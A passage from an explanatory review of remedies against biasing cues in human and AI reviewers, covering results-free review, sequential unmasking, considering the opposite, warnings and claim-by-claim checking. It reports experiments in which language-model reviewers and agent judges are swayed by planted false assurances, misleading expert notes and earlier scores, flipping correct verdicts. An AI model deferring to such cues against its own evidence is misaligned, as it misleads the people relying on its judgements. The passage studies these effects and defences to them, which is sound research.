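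The deletion also removed true assurances. When all the notes were true, deleting the assurances lowered the share of vulnerable functions the model found by 10 percentage points. The loss of true assurances may therefore have cancelled out any gain from removing false ones.

### Hiding the results

Reviewers who dislike a finding may mark down the methods behind it, so some journals ask them to judge the methods first. Button, Bal and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing the ends from justifying the means*, describe two ways to do this. In a *registered report*, reviewers assess the plan before the study begins, and the journal commits to publishing the outcome. Reviewers can then improve the design, but the study may start several months late. In *results-free review*, the authors submit a finished study without its results and discussion. Reviewers accept or reject it on the background and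 methods, and may check the rest after a provisional acceptance.

Button and colleagues argue that results change how reviewers see a weak design. If a small study finds nothing, reviewers blame the small sample. If it finds an effect, they may be impressed that it did so with so few subjects. This is a mistake, because a small sample weakens a positive result too. Suppose a study has a 20 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent chance of reporting one that isn't there. By Bayes' rule, a positive result multiplies the odds of a real effect by 4 (0.20/0.05). In a larger study with an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, it would multiply them by 16. Reviewers who haven't seen the result can't excuse a small sample because the study found an effect.

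If Koehler is right that a surprising result can be a sign of a hidden fault, hiding the results prevents reviewers from using that sign, although a later check of the full paper might let them use it. Button and colleagues argue for the method but don't test it. They were announcing a pilot at the journal *BMC Psychology*, with a randomised trial to follow.

The same remedy would be easy to test on a model, because a program could remove the results from a manuscript before the model reviewed it. Comparing these reviews with the model's reviews of the full paper would show how much the findings affect its assessment of the methods.

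### Revealing the evidence in steps

Some information is a source of bias at one moment and necessary at another. A DNA examiner must eventually see the suspect's profile, but seeing it too early may suggest which faint signals in a crime-scene sample to count as real. *Sequential unmasking* deals with this by controlling the order in which the examiner sees things:

1. A colleague who knows the case gives the examiner only the crime-scene sample.
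2. The examiner interprets the sample and records the result, including whether it is good enough for a comparison.
3. The colleague releases the suspect's profile, and the examiner makes the comparison.
4. If the examiner needs more background, the colleague releases it one piece at a time.
5. The examiner records any change of mind and the reason for it, and keeps the original interpretation on file.

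Under this procedure, the analysts in the Georgia rape case would have had to interpret the mixture before they saw the accused man's profile. The procedure can't stop an examiner from deferring to a detective at the last step, but the file would show that the opinion changed and when.

Liu and Gao tried something similar with deepseek-chat. The model first gave a verdict on a function without notes. It then saw the notes in the same conversation, with a statement that the tool was sometimes wrong, and was told to change its verdict only if a note it had confirmed in the code gave a concrete reason to. This was the only strategy that made true notes measurably useful. Accuracy was 5 points higher than when the model saw the same notes from the start (p = 0.023). Liu and Gao developed the strategy on one set of functions and did not include it in their final test.

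Committing to a verdict did little against false assurances, where accuracy also rose by about 5 points but on fewer functions. One reason may be that committing helps only if the verdict is right. Without notes, deepseek-chat found just 45 percent of the vulnerable functions in the main set, so the verdict it committed to was often wrong.

### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases come from a failure to think of possibilities that conflict with one's current view. Someone reading a study of the death penalty, for example, might consider the opposite by asking whether they would rate its methods the same if the results had been reversed. Lord and colleagues tested the idea in two experiments with 150 people, one on how people evaluate evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions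 of someone's personality.

Researchers told some participants to consider the opposite and gave others materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. Both approaches reduced bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This suggests that participants mainly needed a specific way to find what they were overlooking, rather than more motivation to be fair.

In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that considering the opposite also works on experts, who were less swayed by an anchor after listing arguments against it. They argue that an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, and that listing counterarguments brings to mind facts that don't. In a second study, the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite were additive. The technique may therefore shift judgments in the other direction without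 reducing the anchor's own effect, in which case it could shift them too far.

Jhaveri and colleagues tested two prompts of this kind on the number puzzle. In *Think-in-Opposites*, the model had to pick one property of its last three numbers and propose a new set with the opposite property. In *Dual-Goal*, it had to find two rules, called DAX and MED, where MED covered everything that DAX excluded. The feedback was then "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no. In principle, this makes the habit of positive testing useful, because a positive test of the MED rule is a negative test of the DAX rule.

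In the main result, the prompts raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 percent, but this average covers only the six models that reasoned at length before answering. The table gives simple averages across models, and the ratio is again of disconfirming to confirming tests.

| Prompt | Success, reasoning | Ratio, reasoning | Success, no reasoning | Ratio, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
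| Ordinary | 42% | 0.30 | 19% | 0.44 |
| Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 0.46 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Dual-Goal | 57% | 0.65 | 13% | 0.46 |

Dual-Goal made the models without reasoning perform worse, perhaps because they had trouble keeping track of two rules. Among the reasoning models, it raised the ratio about twice as much as Think-in-Opposites did but improved success by only 2 points more. If one-sided testing were the main cause of failure, the larger change in testing should have brought a clearly larger improvement. The prompts may also have helped in other ways, for example by making the models try more varied numbers.

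Jhaveri and colleagues then tried to replace the Think-in-Opposites prompt with fine-tuning. They recorded how two Qwen3 models chose their tests under the prompt, then fine-tuned each model to make the same choices under the ordinary prompt. The training set had 72,000 examples from 1,600 games. On new rules, the fine-tuned models did about as well without the Think-in-Opposites prompt as they had with it. A small model trained on a larger model's choices under that prompt nearly tripled its success rate.

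The training also helped with a different puzzle, working out which objects switch on a machine, but it helped less than using the prompt directly on that puzzle. The researchers then gave the models competition maths problems, told them when an answer was wrong and allowed up to five more tries. After the training, the smaller model eventually solved 60 percent of one set of problems, up from 33 percent, and 40 percent of another, up from 30 percent. The larger model's gains were not statistically significant.

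The maths result is encouraging but ambiguous, because a model that varies its attempts more will find the answer more often over six tries even if it is just as likely to stick with its first idea. None of these tasks included an earlier verdict or any other cue, so it is not yet known whether the same training would help a model reviewer resist one.

### Asking in both framings

For a framed question, considering the opposite means asking it the other way round. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) describes a procedure that does this in four calls to a model. The model answers a question, rewrites the question with the opposite framing, writes a guideline for answering both versions fairly and then revises its answer. On questions about social stereotypes, the procedure reduced the difference in bias between the two framings by 92 percent on average across eight small and medium-sized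 models.

Lim and colleagues also added the steps one at a time. The table shows the framing gap for Llama 3.1 8B on questions about three topics. A gap of 0 means equal bias under both framings.

| Steps | Disability | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 12.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Add revision | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Add a guideline | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Add the opposite framing | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

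The paper concludes that all the steps are necessary. But in this model, revising the answer accounted for most of the improvement on disability and race, and the opposite framing clearly helped only on disability. Revising the answer may therefore matter more than using the opposite framing.

Answering the questions was also easier than reviewing. Each question described a situation without enough information to answer, so the correct reply was always "unknown". A procedure that made a model say "unknown" more often would close the framing gap, but a reviewer has to reach a verdict.

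A reviewing system could instead ask "Is this paper flawed?" and "Is this paper sound?" in separate sessions and send any paper with contradictory answers to a person. In the experiment on opposite questions, GPT-5-mini gave contradictory answers on about 6 percent of items, which would be manageable to check. The smallest Llama model did so on two thirds, so people would have to check most papers. The method would also miss errors that a model makes under both wordings.

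### Telling the reviewer to ignore the cue

A warning takes almost no effort to give, but people find it hard to follow. Reviewers who don't notice an influence don't know how much to correct for it, and may correct too little or too much. The cue may also have already affected which passages they read closely. In the Madrid fingerprint test, the researchers told the examiners to ignore the background story, and four of the five still changed their verdicts.

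Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a warning on GPT-4.1, along with an instruction to analyse each criterion step by step. The table shows the model's average scores, from 0 to 5, for a summary about relativity.

| Prompt | No earlier score | Low earlier score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

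The warning raised the model's score whether or not the model saw a low earlier score, so the earlier score still lowered the verdict by about as much as before. When the earlier score was present, the warning raised the verdict from 3.82 to 4.04. A trial that tested the warning only in that condition would have made it look effective.

The new score for this summary depended on the value of the earlier one with the ordinary prompt, but not with the warning. The model apparently stopped using the number but was still affected by the statement that the text was a revision with a low score, so the original effect may have had two parts.

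The warning worked better on the messaging campaigns, where the verdict was a category. With the warning, GPT-4.1 changed 4.3 percent of its correct verdicts to match a wrong label, down from 10.2 percent without it. A warning that works for one task can therefore fail for another, even with the same model.

Brown and colleagues tested four remedies against the false expert note, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent judge:

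- **Warning.** One line told the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion.
- **Evidence checklist.** The judge had to work out the task's requirements and cite something it had observed for each.
- **Learned guidance.** The judge received written advice based on its past runs, such as to verify claims before trusting them.
- **Second pass.** A further call, without tools, overturned any failing verdict that did not cite a specific observed failure.

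The last column of the table shows how often the note corrected the judge's mistakes.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts made wrong | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Warning | 5% | 12% |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% |
| Learned guidance | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% |

The warning prevented the most harm, which fits Brown and colleagues' view that this judge mostly deferred to the note after finding the right evidence. If the judge had failed to find the evidence, a warning not to defer would have helped little, and the checklist should have helped more. The researchers caution that they wrote the warning knowing what kind of cue the judge would face, so it might work less well against an unexpected one.

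They also stress that the remedies removed more of the helpful changes than the harmful ones. This is true of the warning in percentage points, since it cut helpful changes by 18 points and harmful ones by 13. Proportionally, it cut harmful changes more, by 72 percent compared with 60 percent for helpful ones. Most of the helpful changes had not come from better investigation anyway.

The value of the warning depends on how often the notes are right. Suppose a note contradicts the judge on 100 items, and the judge was right on 75 of them. Without a warning, the judge loses 13.5 correct verdicts on average and gains 7.5, a net loss of 6. With the warning, the net loss is less than 1. If the judge was right on only 50, it has a net gain of 6 correct verdicts without the warning and 3.5 with it. On these figures, the warning improves accuracy only when the judge is right in more than 58 percent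 of the disagreements.

Liu and Gao's results are a reason for caution about remedies that look good in a single trial. They changed each assurance from a statement that a condition holds to a claim for the model to verify. On 83 vulnerable functions with false assurances, deepseek-chat's accuracy rose from 64 to 82 percent (p = 0.001 after correction for testing several strategies). On 66 new functions, it rose only from 38 to 45 percent, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

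The new wording had been the best of four strategies on the first set of functions. The best of several results is likely to be partly due to luck, and correcting the p-value doesn't remove that luck from the effect size. False assurances also did somewhat less harm on the new functions, so the remedy had less harm to undo.

### Checking claims one at a time

Information that exposes a false claim may not help unless the model uses it. Liu and Gao printed the text of each line that a note cited, which put the contradiction beside the false claim, but this did not help.

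They had more success when they used a separate call to have the model check every claim against the code, quote the deciding line, and mark the claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear. The model then reviewed the function in a new call, which listed the refuted claims as contradicted by the code. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54 to 66 percent (p = 0.002). Its accuracy with true notes did not change. They had fixed the method and the analysis in advance, so this result is much firmer than the one for the new wording.

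For qwen-plus, accuracy under false assurances rose from 78 to 84 percent, while the share of vulnerable functions found with true notes fell by 5 percentage points. Neither change was statistically significant. The extra call roughly doubles the number of calls, so its value needs to be tested on a new model before it is used there.

The 12-point gain for deepseek-chat is larger than the harm it was meant to undo. On the same test set, false assurances had lowered the model's accuracy by only 6 points compared with true notes. The list of refuted claims may also have given the model new help, because a statement that the code contradicts an assurance about a missing check is in effect a warning about the flaw. This would also explain why silently removing the refuted claims had helped only half as much in earlier trials.

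Another approach makes a model collect evidence before it gives a verdict. For code smells, Fahad and colleagues used a prompt that told the model to work through a checklist of signs in the code and base its rating on how many it found. The share of ratings that changed fell from 38–73 percent under the biased prompts to 12–46 percent with the checklist. False agreement with the claim that the code was clean fell from at least 78 percent to 21–69 percent.

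It isn't clear which part of the prompt was responsible. The new prompt also warned the model that the user's claim was unverified and replaced a direct instruction to answer "none" with a report of what the user had said. The rule for turning signs into a rating may have made the models more likely to report a smell regardless of the evidence they found.

More stable verdicts were not always accurate. When Qwen 2.5 Coder used the new prompt to look for classes that only hold data, 18 percent of its positive findings were correct. That is about the share of samples in the study that contained a code smell, so flagging code at random would have done about as well.

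### A reviewer with no memory of the cue

An editor can't make a human reviewer forget a rejection note, but can open a new session with a model and leave the note out. The editor can also run the model's review several times with and without the note to see how much the note changes the review of that paper. A journal would need several new reviewers for each paper to get the same information from people.

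Separate sessions can also keep evidence from being counted twice. One session could assess the manuscript without seeing the earlier verdict, and a program could then combine its finding with that verdict using Bayes' rule. This requires good estimates of how often the model and the earlier reviewer are wrong, which few journals have. It also requires their errors to be independent, which is unlikely for two sessions with the same model.

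Leaving out context can cause errors. A function that doesn't check its input may look unsafe even though another part of the program has already checked it, and a reviewer who doesn't know this will raise a false alarm. The editor or software that removes context must therefore determine what is relevant before the review begins, and can get it wrong.

Brown and colleagues argue that a judge should see earlier verdicts but give them credit only when its own investigation confirms them. This would prevent most blind deference, but it is stricter than Bayes' rule. For example, the judge should give some weight to a reliable statistician's report of having rerun an analysis, even if the judge can't open the data to confirm it.
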